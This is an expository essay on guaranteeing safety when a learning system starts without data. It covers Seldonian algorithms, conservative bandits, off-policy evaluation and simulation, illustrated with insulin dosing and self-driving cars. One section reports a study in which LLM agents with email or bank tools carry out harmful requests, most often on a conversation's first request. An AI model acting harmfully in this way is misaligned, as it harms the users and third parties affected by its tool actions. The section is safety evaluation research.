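An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" (NSF) is Seldonian by definition, so NSF is the natural output when there are no data and no assumptions, but it gives the doctor no guidance on what to do next.

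Whether NSF is safe depends on what happens after it. The designer adopts the condition g(NSF) ≤ 0 as a convention, and nobody measures it. The patient will still do something, such as skip her dose, guess one or follow a leaflet, and each of these is a policy with its own harm rate. If the clinic's rule is that patients skip the dose after NSF, an algorithm that returns NSF has in effect recommended skipping it, and the empty-batch argument applies to that policy as it does to any other.

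The framework's designers concede that it may not be viable unless an older policy can stay in use. Even then, the safety test may never check that policy, because the 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues does not require the policy to be in Θ, the set of solutions the algorithm searches.

The preprint misprints the condition as g(NSF) > 0. That sign would make NSF unacceptable and contradict the preprint's statement, one paragraph later, that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. The 2019 version has the correct sign, g(NSF) ≤ 0.

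Taken literally, though, the wrong sign describes a real situation in which a patient needs a dose and getting none is itself a harm. In that case, neither the trivial algorithm nor the one that returns NSF 95% of the time is still Seldonian. With an empty batch, a Seldonian algorithm then exists only if some policy, or some random mixture of policies, is safe enough in every world that remains possible.

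### The first batch comes from acting

Some policy has to choose the doses while the first data are collected. That policy may be supported by records from an earlier policy, but the first policy of all chose doses when no records existed, so no safety test can have approved it.

The Seldonian guarantee limits the probability that a(D) is unacceptable, but it doesn't limit the harm done while gathering the batch D. An algorithm could satisfy its constraint even if every third day in the batch was harmful.

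Suppose the doctor tries an untested calculator for 29 days, hoping to see no harm. If its true harm rate is 40%, she should expect about 12 harmful days. The safety test will almost certainly, and correctly, return NSF, but by then the patient has already had low blood sugar. The doctor can limit the harm by stopping early, but even a rule that stops the trial at the first harmful day takes effect only after the patient has been harmed once.

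The zero-failure formula requires about 3/L trials for such a test when the limit L is small and δ is 5%. A policy whose harm rate is exactly L will therefore cause about three harmful events, on average, over the full test. This number is the same for every small L. If the harm is a mild dip in blood sugar, three events may be acceptable in exchange for the information. If the harm is a death, about three people will die on average when the policy is exactly at the limit, and more when it is worse.

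### Self-driving cars

Road deaths are a harm of this second kind, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out what it would take to test for them. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as one trial and wrote the zero-failure formula as

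C = 1 − Rⁿ,

where C is the confidence level, R the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, and n the number of miles. For 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, this test would cause three deaths on average.

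Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a death. By the same formula, that record is compatible with a death rate of up to 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Even at the 50% confidence level that the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, showing a death rate no higher than the human rate would take about 64 million miles.

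The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the figure assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers by a given margin, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Showing a death rate 20% below the human one would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet, and showing one 5% below would take 215 billion miles. Less severe harms take less driving to test for because they are more common. The distance for a 20% improvement falls to 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

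The human rate is uncertain and changes over time, but even these figures are calculated as if it were known and fixed. Drivers fail to report many injuries and crashes, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The cars also change. Miles driven before a substantial software update come from the old version, so using them to judge the new one requires assuming that it is at least as safe.

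Developers reduced the danger of test drives to the public by putting trained operators behind the wheel, ready to take over. But the record then shows how the car and operator performed together. To learn about the car alone, developers have to work out afterwards whether it would have crashed if the operator had not stepped in.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving cannot establish that self-driving cars are safe before they are released, at least for deaths and injuries. They recommended other evidence, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, but warned that uncertainty would remain. They therefore proposed pilot studies before widespread use, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and regulation designed to change as evidence came in.

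Ten years later, the 275 million miles they called for are within reach. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, reports one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him. The Waymo car may well have been blameless, but the benchmark of 1.09 includes every road death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. If it were the only death in all 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The bound would not fall to 1.09 until about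 435 million total miles, and only if nobody else died. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately.

The evidence is much stronger for more common harms. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by US insurers, independently compared the two over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This fits the 2016 calculations, in which detecting a large difference in a common harm takes far fewer miles than detecting a small difference in a rare one.

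These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and that it rarely snows in the cities covered. It also says that the IIHS study supports Waymo's figures but does not verify them, since it used an older and smaller set of miles. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers'. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion.

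We can reasonably expect cars with so few serious crashes to cause fewer deaths too, assuming that the failures that kill people resemble those that injure them. A rare software fault that kills without first causing many lesser crashes would violate that assumption.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz. The miles in the IIHS study date from 2021 to 2024, so this evidence could not have justified the opening. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers were already sharing the risk while the cars produced the favourable data.

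## Starting from a policy already in use

Most new systems replace a policy already in use. Before a clinic installs a new bolus calculator, for example, an older calculator, a doctor or a fixed rule is already choosing its patients' doses. The Seldonian framework handles the cold start by keeping that older policy in use until a candidate passes the safety test. In the insulin experiment of Thomas and colleagues, a result of "No Solution Found" (NSF) meant that the simulated patient kept the physician's settings.

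### A limit relative to the baseline

Whether the baseline satisfies the constraint depends on how the user defines harm. The insulin experiment uses a relative constraint, g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ], whose two terms cancel when θ is the baseline θ₀, so g(θ₀) = 0. The baseline therefore meets this constraint in any environment, and an algorithm can return it without any data.

This constraint requires only that a new policy be no worse than the old one. If the old policy causes low blood sugar on 30% of days, it counts as acceptable, and so does a new policy that causes it on 29%. Thomas and colleagues accept this consequence. In their supplement, they repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, starting each one from the same range of settings, although the range suited some of them badly. For every patient, the algorithm did worse than that patient's own starting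 policy in well under 5% of trials. This result doesn't show that any of the ten ended up with an acceptable amount of low blood sugar.

The supplement also includes a deliberately poor starting range of settings, which left one patient's blood sugar too low at some times and too high at others. The algorithm needed little data to find policies that reduced both problems. Because a bad baseline is easy to beat, a new policy may pass a test that only requires improvement on the baseline soonest when the patient is still far from safe.

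An absolute limit, such as the doctor's 10% of days, also applies to the baseline. Suppose the old policy's true harm rate is 8%. The doctor would need roughly 1,300 days of records, or about three and a half years, to have an 80% chance of confirming with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. A relative limit avoids this requirement only because it doesn't establish how harmful the baseline is.

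### Saving up for a trial day

While the clinic uses the baseline policy, it learns mostly about that policy. If the baseline varies its doses, the clinic can reweight the records to estimate how other policies would do, but someone still has to try the doses that the baseline never gives. Conservative bandits can limit how far total results fall below the baseline's during such trials.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, start from a fictional company whose manager wants to try new versions of a web page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. This is a bandit problem in which the same actions are available in every round. Let μ₀ be the average reward of the existing page and μ(s) the average reward of the page chosen in round s. The company's constraint is

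μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t for every round t,

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that it can afford to lose. Every round with the old page adds αμ₀ to a budget. The learner may try something else once the budget covers the worst plausible result.

For the calculator, suppose the doctor knows that the baseline is harmful on 8% of days. At any point, she allows the expected number of harmful days to exceed the baseline's by up to 10%, so her limit is 8.8% of days. She knows nothing about the new policy, so she assumes that a day on it will be harmful. After n baseline days and one trial day, the expected number of harmful days is at most 0.08n + 1, and her limit is 0.088(n + 1). The trial first falls within the limit at n = 114, when both expressions equal 10.12, so the patient can try the new policy on day 115.

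The α in the formula is a share of the reward, so it differs from her 10%. If each harm-free day earns a reward of 1, the baseline averages 0.92 a day. She lets that average fall to 0.912, so α is about 0.0087. If she had set α to 10%, harmful days could have risen from 8% to 17.2%, and the first trial could have come after only nine baseline days.

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats this calculation every round. It picks the action with the highest plausible reward, then checks whether the running total would stay within the limit if every action tried so far were as bad as its confidence interval allows. If not, it uses the baseline for that round. Good results on trial days raise the bottom of the interval, which leaves room for more trials within the limit.

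This is very slow for a single patient. With δ at 5% and one alternative policy, the lower end of the paper's simplest interval stays at zero until the patient has completed 26 trial days, even if all of them were harm-free. Each trial day needs its own 114 baseline days, so the first 26 would take more than eight years. The paper's tighter interval would shorten the wait, and an interval designed for yes-or-no outcomes would shorten it further, but the first trial day would still come only after 114 baseline days.

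Caution also reduces reward. Bandit researchers measure this loss as regret, the gap between the learner's reward and what the best action would have earned. One simple cautious strategy is to use the baseline until the budget can cover all future exploration, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), which is 125 for the calculator. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, and a matching lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid such a term in the worst case. Requiring the limit to hold only at the end, rather than in every round, would not improve the regret guarantee.

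These results assume that each action has a fixed average reward and that the noise is independent from round to round. They also assume at first that the learner knows μ₀, although Wu and colleagues show that having to estimate it adds little difficulty. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to decisions that depend on the details of each case, again with both known and unknown baselines. The assumption of fixed rewards is doubtful for insulin, because an evening dose can still affect the next morning and a patient's needs change over the years.

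*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) names health care and investment as natural uses, because neither can tolerate losses beyond the baseline's. Investment seems the better fit, since the constraint limits only the total loss. A company can spend last month's savings on this month's experiment, but 114 uneventful days don't make a coma on day 115 any less serious. A clinic with 115 patients could build the whole budget in a day by keeping 114 of them on the baseline, and the remaining patient would bear all of the added risk.

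### Changing a policy where the records are good

Another approach, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), moves away from the baseline only in situations that the records cover well. The original method protected a single measure of performance. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to the Seldonian framework and protects several measures at once, so an algorithm can't reduce the number of high readings by allowing more low ones.

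The method works on problems with a finite list of states and actions. For each state x and action a, the algorithm computes an error bound e(x, a), which shrinks as the records of that action in that state accumulate. A new policy π may differ from the baseline π_b only as far as

Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε for every state x,

where ε is a number that the user sets. Suppose a state has two possible doses, with error bounds of 0.05 for the usual dose and 0.15 for a larger one, and ε is 0.1. Moving a share m of the probability from one dose to the other uses up 0.2m, so the new policy may move up to half. If the clinic has hardly ever given the larger dose and its error bound is 0.95, the policy may move only a tenth. Within these limits, the algorithm maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. It also requires that, according to a model fitted to the data, the change makes no objective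 worse in any state.

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on every objective, up to an allowance of

ε · v_max / (1 − γ).

Here v_max is the largest possible expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so even the smallest fixed setting, ε = 0.01, allows a drop as large as v_max. At such settings the theorem gives little protection, so the method has to be judged by its measured failure rates.

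The researchers simulated 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, and they counted a failure whenever the new policy did worse than the baseline on either task. With the permitted failure rate, δ, set at 10%, SPIBB stayed below it at every amount of data from 10 to 2,000 recorded episodes, though a looser ε led to more failures. A second method, which estimates each objective by reweighting and applies an ordinary safety test, also stayed below the limit. When the researchers tuned ε, SPIBB improved on the baseline by more than the second method did with the same data. An algorithm that maximised the weighted sum of the objectives often failed, however many episodes it had.

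They also applied the method to the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The policy decides how much intravenous fluid and how much of a blood-pressure drug to give. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that doctors had rarely used. In 722 of the 750 patient states, doctors most often gave no blood-pressure drug. A policy trained on survival alone recommended the drug in 562 of those 722 states. The two SPIBB policies that departed furthest from the doctors' practice recommended it in 93 and 134 of them.

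No patient received these treatments. The researchers estimated every result from old records and warn against using the policies in hospitals. The estimates also show why a second objective matters. The unconstrained policy had a higher estimated survival score than the doctors (97.7 against 64.8, on a scale from −100 to 100), but it relied on many treatments for which the records offer little evidence.

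To enforce an absolute limit, the algorithm needs a lower bound on the baseline's performance. It adds the estimated improvement to this bound and subtracts an error term. If the result falls short of the limit, the algorithm returns NSF. A doctor with a 10% limit can therefore use SPIBB, but she still has to establish how harmful the old policy is.

### Replacing the baseline while it runs

SPIBB processes one batch of data and stops. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) describe the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which keeps learning as new data arrive. They designed it for search engines, where poor document rankings annoy users. They define safety relative to a baseline, the company's existing system, which they assume it can always run without risk.

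SEA starts by using the existing system to rank results and trains a new policy in the background on the resulting clicks. After each query, it computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's average reward and an upper confidence bound on the current policy's. When the lower bound reaches the upper one, the new policy replaces the current one and can show rankings that the old policy seldom or never produced. The next candidate then has to pass the same test against this new policy.

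The abstract of the SEA paper claims that SEA "never performs worse than the baseline policy", but the theorem guarantees only that, at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ, since either of the two bounds can fail. With δ at 5%, that probability is at least 90%. The proof covers a single moment, but SEA runs its check after every query, so the chance that at least one check goes wrong grows with the number of checks. A guarantee for the whole run needs bounds built for repeated tests.

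SEA's bounds are also loose until there are many rounds of data. They contain a term of about 7b · ln(2/δ)/(3t), where t is the number of rounds and b is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest probability with which the old policy chose any action. If the old policy chose a particular dose only 1% of the time, b is 100, and this term alone stays above 0.1 for about 8,600 rounds. A search engine may handle that many queries in minutes, but a patient who eats three meals a day would need almost eight years.

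### Regulating an untested policy

SEA keeps a new policy out of use until it passes. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* lets an untested policy act immediately, but only as far as data from a safe policy support it. The user names a tolerated risk α, such as 10% harmful days, and supplies a baseline π₀ whose true risk is at most α. An optimiser supplies a new policy π₁, about whose safety nobody needs to know anything. The method then blends the two:

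π^(β)(a|x) ∝ min(π₁(a|x), β · π₀(a|x)).

It caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the baseline's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the baseline usually gives 4 units of insulin before a certain meal and the new policy prefers 6.

| Dose | Baseline | Blend, β = 0.5 | Blend, β = 2 | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 units | 25% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
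| 6 units | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

A very small β gives back the baseline, and a β of 12 or more gives the new policy in full.

To choose β, the algorithm reweights the baseline's records to estimate the risk of each blend. It starts from the smallest β and stops before the first blend whose estimated risk exceeds α. The estimate includes one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome, to allow for the next, unseen case. When the blend is simply the baseline, all records have equal weight, and the condition for k harmful days out of n becomes

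(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With α at 10%, nine days without harm are enough for the blend to pass, whereas the Seldonian test needs 29. If 8 of 100 days were harmful, the left-hand side is 8.9%, so the blend still passes. The Seldonian test returns NSF because the exact binomial bound is about 14%.

The conformal method can pass with less data because it limits the harm rate only on average across batches. If half of all possible batches led to a policy with a 2% harm rate and the other half to one with 18%, the average would be 10%, which satisfies the conformal bound. But half the batches would lead to a policy over the 10% limit, so a Seldonian algorithm would have a failure probability of 50%. Conversely, if 95% of batches led to a harm rate of exactly 10% and the other 5% to a policy that harms the patient every day, the Seldonian constraint would hold at δ = 5% even though the average harm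 rate would be 14.5%. A company that deploys many separately calibrated systems may care most about the average, but the doctor has one batch and one patient, so the Seldonian form suits her better.

Even the bound on the average isn't exactly α. For losses between 0 and B, the theorem gives

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε now measures stability: how much, in relative terms, the chosen β changes on average when one record replaces another. With α at 10%, B at 1 and an ε of 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute once the system has gone through several rounds of improvement. The researchers approximate them, so the experiments have to show whether the guarantee survives.

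In one experiment, a program chose records to add to its training data from three collections, on robot arms, aircraft wings and health care use. The researchers marked some records as off limits and set α at 20%. The method kept violations near 20% while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases they were better than without any control.

A harder experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and many possible sequences broke the rules of the simulated problem. The safe policy came from training the model on improvements that a genetic algorithm had found, starting from one valid sequence. As the model then learned from its own scores without restraint, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80%. Conformal control kept the share near the chosen level. With α above 0.6, the controlled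 search did slightly better than the unrestrained one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

These results are encouraging for problems in which a violation means a wasted attempt. They provide little evidence about medicine, where nobody would accept a tolerance of 60%. A third experiment involved removing false claims from medical answers, but it tested a related method that sets a filter's threshold and doesn't change the policy. The paper's claim that safe exploration is possible "from the first moment of deployment" refers to the new policy's deployment. By then the safe policy has already been acting and supplying calibration data, and the user has to know from another source that its risk is at most α.

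### Baselines that never vary

A safe, well-documented baseline can still be useless for learning. If the old calculator used the same settings every day, its records would contain no information about other settings. Thomas and colleagues avoided this in their experiment by drawing new settings from the physician's range each day, and they note that any improvement requires some such variation.

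If the baseline always gives 5 units, conformal control's blend can never give 6, however good the new policy is, because the baseline's probability for 6 units is zero and β times zero is zero for every β. SEA would have to divide by that same zero, and SPIBB has no records of 6 units from which to shrink its error bound. Conservative bandits can still make progress, because they treat an untried action as having the worst possible outcome and use the budget to cover the loss from trying it.

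Public institutions often use fixed rules because officials want decisions to be consistent and easy to explain. Some American courts use pre-trial risk assessments, which turn facts such as a defendant's age and criminal record into scores and a recommendation for the judge. Defendants with the same facts always get the same recommendation. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) tried to improve one such rule with data from a field experiment. The experiment randomised whether judges saw the recommendation, but the recommendation still followed the fixed rule.

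When the existing policy is a fixed rule, it treats similar cases the same way, so the data do not show how those cases would have turned out under a different decision. One method fills this gap with assumptions about how outcomes can change from one kind of case to another. It works out the worst result each new rule could have, given the data and these assumptions, and picks the rule whose worst result is best. The existing rule is always among the options, so the method keeps it unless the evidence supports a change. The policy-maker can then limit the probability of doing worse than before. However, this guarantee depends on the assumptions, which data from a fixed rule cannot fully test.

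The doctor could instead vary the baseline on purpose, for example by randomly moving the dose slightly up or down. This produces useful records for doses near the usual one. But the varied policy is a new policy, and it isn't necessarily safe just because the fixed one is. She needs some reason to believe that small changes in the dose have small effects.

### When there is no baseline

Without an older policy, a relative constraint has no θ₀, a conservative bandit has no safe action to build a budget from, and conformal control has nothing to blend the new policy with. *Conformal Policy Control* treats this as a minor obstacle, because any default will do, even random choice, as long as its risk is at most α, and a user who knows little can set a high α. This is mathematically correct, but a doctor who raises her limit until random dosing meets it has given up the protection she wanted.

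More often, a baseline exists but comes from somewhere else. A calculator may have years of good records in adults and none in children. A newly diagnosed patient has no dosing history, so the doctor has to choose the first settings from basic facts such as age and weight. Thomas and colleagues call it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find the best settings for an individual this way. If the doctor makes that first guess the baseline, θ₀, it immediately satisfies a relative constraint, even if it gives the patient low blood sugar every other day. The doctor needs evidence from outside the patient's records to show that it meets her 10% limit.

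## Borrowing data from other policies, people and simulators

To judge a patient's first dose, the doctor could borrow data collected under a different dosing policy, from other patients, or from a simulator. Each source requires an assumption that connects its data to her patient and her new policy. More borrowed data will narrow the confidence bound, but the assumption may still be false.

### Another policy's records

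A developer can test a new classifier by running it on old cases and counting its errors. As UMass explains, this doesn't work for a policy, because a different policy would have produced different data. If a patient took 4 units yesterday, the data don't show what 6 units would have done. Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's results from data gathered under another, and high-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a confidence bound to the estimate.

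The usual method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight that depends on how often the new policy would have taken the same action. Suppose that once a day the old policy π₀ picks one of two doses at random, A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%. The new policy π picks A 20% of the time and B 80%. B days are too rare in the old records, so the algorithm counts each of them 80/20 = 4 times, and it counts each A day 20/80 = 0.25 times. In general, the weight of action a is w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a). If Z is 1 on a harmful day and 0 otherwise, then

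E[w(a) · Z | π₀] = Σₐ π₀(a) · (π(a)/π₀(a)) · E[Z | a] = Σₐ π(a) · E[Z | a] = h(π).

The old policy's probabilities cancel, so the average weighted label in the old records estimates the new policy's harm rate. Suppose 5% of A days and 10% of B days are harmful. A thousand days under the old policy would contain about 40 harmful A days and 20 harmful B days, a harm rate of 6%. The weighted count is 40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 90, which gives 9%, the new policy's true harm rate.

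The estimate is right on average but much noisier. A weighted label can be as large as 4 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin is four times as wide. With 1,000 safety days, it grows from 3.9 percentage points to 15.5. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of records, so returning to 3.9 points takes 16 times the data, which is 16,000 days, or about 44 years of records from one patient. A bound that uses the observed spread widens less, because most weighted labels are far below 4. In this example, it would need about four times as many days as a direct test of the new policy.

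When a record contains several decisions, its weight is the product of their individual weights. If a record covers ten such choices and the old policy picked B every time, the weight is 4¹⁰, or about a million. The new policy would pick B ten times in a row in about 11% of records, but the old one does so in only about one in ten million. A batch of 1,000 records will almost certainly contain no such run, so the estimate will leave out a sequence that the new policy would produce regularly.

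If the old policy never picks B, the data contain no information about B, but the formula still produces an estimate. Suppose the old policy always gives A and 8% of its days are harmful. Each record then has a weight of 0.2, and the estimated harm rate of the new policy is 1.6%, because the missing B days add nothing to the count of harmful days. The doctor can avoid this error by counting harm-free days instead. Their weighted share is 0.2 × 92% = 18.4%, so the harm rate could be as high as 81.6%, which is the correct upper limit when nobody has tried B. Thomas and colleagues score good results in this way in their 2015 marketing paper, and note that importance sampling underestimates a new policy's performance when the old policy never takes some of the new policy's actions.

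Counting good days also makes the t-test less dangerous. Most records have small weights and a few have huge ones, so a batch that lacks the huge ones has a low average and a small spread. This makes an upper bound on harm too low, but it only makes a lower bound on good results too cautious. Thomas and colleagues checked the lower bound on a similarly skewed distribution, using 100,000 trials and between 20 and 2,000 samples. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the number of samples grew.

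For a strict guarantee, they cap every weighted score at a number c and use the lower bound

X̄ − √(2s² · ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where X̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the n capped scores. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid, and its margin depends on c instead of the largest possible weight. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c. This bound never failed in the 100,000 trials, though it was very cautious.

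The weights are correct only if π₀(a) is the true probability with which the old policy chose each action. Software can log that probability, but a doctor who chose doses by judgement has no record of it. If she gave larger doses mainly to patients who looked robust, larger doses will look safer in her records than they are. The Seldonian Toolkit's diabetes example avoids this problem by drawing each day's settings uniformly at random from a known range. If a new policy draws uniformly from only a third of that range, days with settings in that third get a weight of 3 and the rest get 0, so the algorithm in effect evaluates the policy on about a third of the days.

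The marketing study in the 2015 paper applied these methods to a policy that chose advertisements for visitors to a web page. The performance floor was the existing policy's estimated performance, and δ was 5%. With up to 3,000 recorded episodes, the algorithm found improvements and never accepted a policy below the floor. The approximate bounds needed less data than the strict one. However, the study ran only ten trials, and by the exact binomial bound, ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26%.

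Thomas and colleagues measured each policy's true performance in 20,000 simulated runs. That is a fair check of the statistics, but real visitors may change their habits after the old data are collected, which the simulation doesn't model. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) call the assumption of a fixed environment typically false, particularly in digital marketing.

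### Other patients and other clinics

Records from other people need a similar correction. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the response in any given case stays the same. For example, a new clinic may see more teenagers than the old one, but teenagers of the same weight who eat the same meal react to a dose in the same way at both. The algorithm can then weight each record by how common such a case is at the new clinic, divided by how common it was at the old one.

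Without records from the new clinic, nobody can estimate that ratio for every combination of age, weight and diet. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the problem by assuming that only the proportions of certain groups change, while the distribution of everything else within each group stays the same. Under this assumption, called demographic shift, the method needs no data from the new setting.

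Suppose a dosing policy is harmful on 5% of adults' days and 20% of teenagers' days. At a clinic where teenagers make up 10% of the days, its harm rate is 6.5%, well within the doctor's limit. At a second clinic, where they make up half, the rate is 12.5%. If the doctor knows the second clinic's proportion beforehand, the algorithm can weight each teenager's day in the first clinic's data by 50/10 = 5 and each adult's day by 50/90 ≈ 0.56, then run the usual safety test.

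More often she knows only a range. The algorithm then computes the upper bound for the worst proportion in that range and compares it with the limit. Assuming a wider range is safer, but fewer policies pass. If teenagers will account for between 10% and 30% of days, the worst harm rate is 9.5%, and the policy can pass with enough data. If they might account for 40%, the worst rate is 11%, and the policy should fail however much data the old clinic has.

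Giguere and colleagues tested their algorithms, called Shifty, on US census records and on the Brazilian student records from the *Science* paper. They trained models on one mix of groups and evaluated them on another. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms and other fairness methods sometimes broke their fairness limits on the new mix, but Shifty's models didn't. Shifty rarely returned NSF, and given enough data its models were as accurate as those trained without a fairness guarantee.

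These results show that the method works when its assumption is true. The researchers created the new mix by resampling a fixed population, so the people within each group stayed the same. That was a sensible way to test the algorithm, but the assumption may not hold at a real clinic. Its teenagers might exercise more than those at the old clinic, and a doctor without data from the new clinic cannot check. The tested version also relies on a t-test, which has the problems already described for small batches, and on a numerical search for the worst proportion. If the search misses it, the bound is too low.

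Reweighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the old data. The theorem as printed requires each group's share of that data to be at least zero, which is always true, but the share must be greater than zero because the weight divides by it. The method therefore cannot help a calculator that has years of records from adults and none from children.

Even if every group is represented, the borrowed guarantee covers patients on average, and the doctor's patient may be unusually sensitive.

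### The first request in a conversation

Data from the same system can also mislead if they come from a later stage of use. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested seven language models as agents with access to tools such as email or a bank account. The researchers wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated settings. Each model received every request either at the start of a conversation or after up to 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the agent had done something harmful or meant to.

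The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

| Model | First request | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
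| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

Every model was least safe on the first request. If a developer tolerated harmful behaviour on at most 10% of requests and tested Gemma-4-26B only after 20 tasks, the model would pass with a rate of 8.2%, even though its rate on first requests is 17.1%. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the test batch contains no first requests to count more heavily.

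The earlier requests seem to matter more than the model's own answers. Adding only the ordinary requests to an otherwise empty conversation raised safety by 17 percentage points on average, while adding only the answers raised it by 8. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. A safety instruction at the start of the conversation helped at every stage but did not close the gap.

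Sun and colleagues recommend giving an agent five to ten ordinary tasks before users can reach it. This precaution seems to have little downside, since it hardly affected the agent's ability to use tools in their tests. However, the weakest model still behaved unsafely on 42% of harmful requests after 20 tasks. They tested only open models and used an AI judge, which may make mistakes, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial products.

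This cold start is easier to deal with than the doctor's. The doctor can't start over with her patient, but this cold start recurs in every conversation, so a developer can open thousands of test conversations before release and measure the first response in each.

### What a simulated test covers

A doctor can simulate a patient's first day of treatment as many times as needed without endangering anyone. The resulting bound may be very tight, but it applies to the simulated patient and may not hold for a real one.

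The diabetes example in the Seldonian Toolkit shows how much a simulated patient can differ from a real one. It uses an open-source approximation of the 2008 version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The program has 30 virtual patients, but for many of them every reasonable setting leads to physically impossible blood sugar levels within hours. The developers therefore chose an adult whose levels were less volatile. They warn that the results may not be realistic and describe the example as a proof of concept. Even a perfect test on this patient would not show how the other 29 would react, let alone a real person.

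The simulator let the developers run a test that no doctor could, trying each of 90 combinations of two calculator settings for 20 days and mapping the results. In one of their later runs, blood sugar dropped so fast that the program had to end the day early. This harms no one in a simulator, so simulation is a good way to rule out bad policies, even if it can't show that the remaining ones are safe.

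Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, make such testing part of the training. Their algorithm searches for a neural-network policy by making small random changes to its weights and moving towards those that do better on a set of scenarios. A scenario consists of a starting state and a series of disturbances. The algorithm then tests the policy on freshly drawn scenarios. If the policy fails any of them, those scenarios join the training set and the search continues. If it passes them all, the algorithm returns the policy with the following guarantee:

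with probability at least 1 − δ, Pr(safety violation or total reward below γ) ≤ ε.

The inner probability is over scenarios drawn from the simulator's model of the environment, and γ is a minimum reward that the algorithm outputs with the policy. In Seldonian terms, ε is the limit on the harm rate and δ is the permitted failure probability. The researchers set both to 1%. The guarantee therefore allows their simulated humanoid to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, although they write that it "never falls regardless of its initial state".

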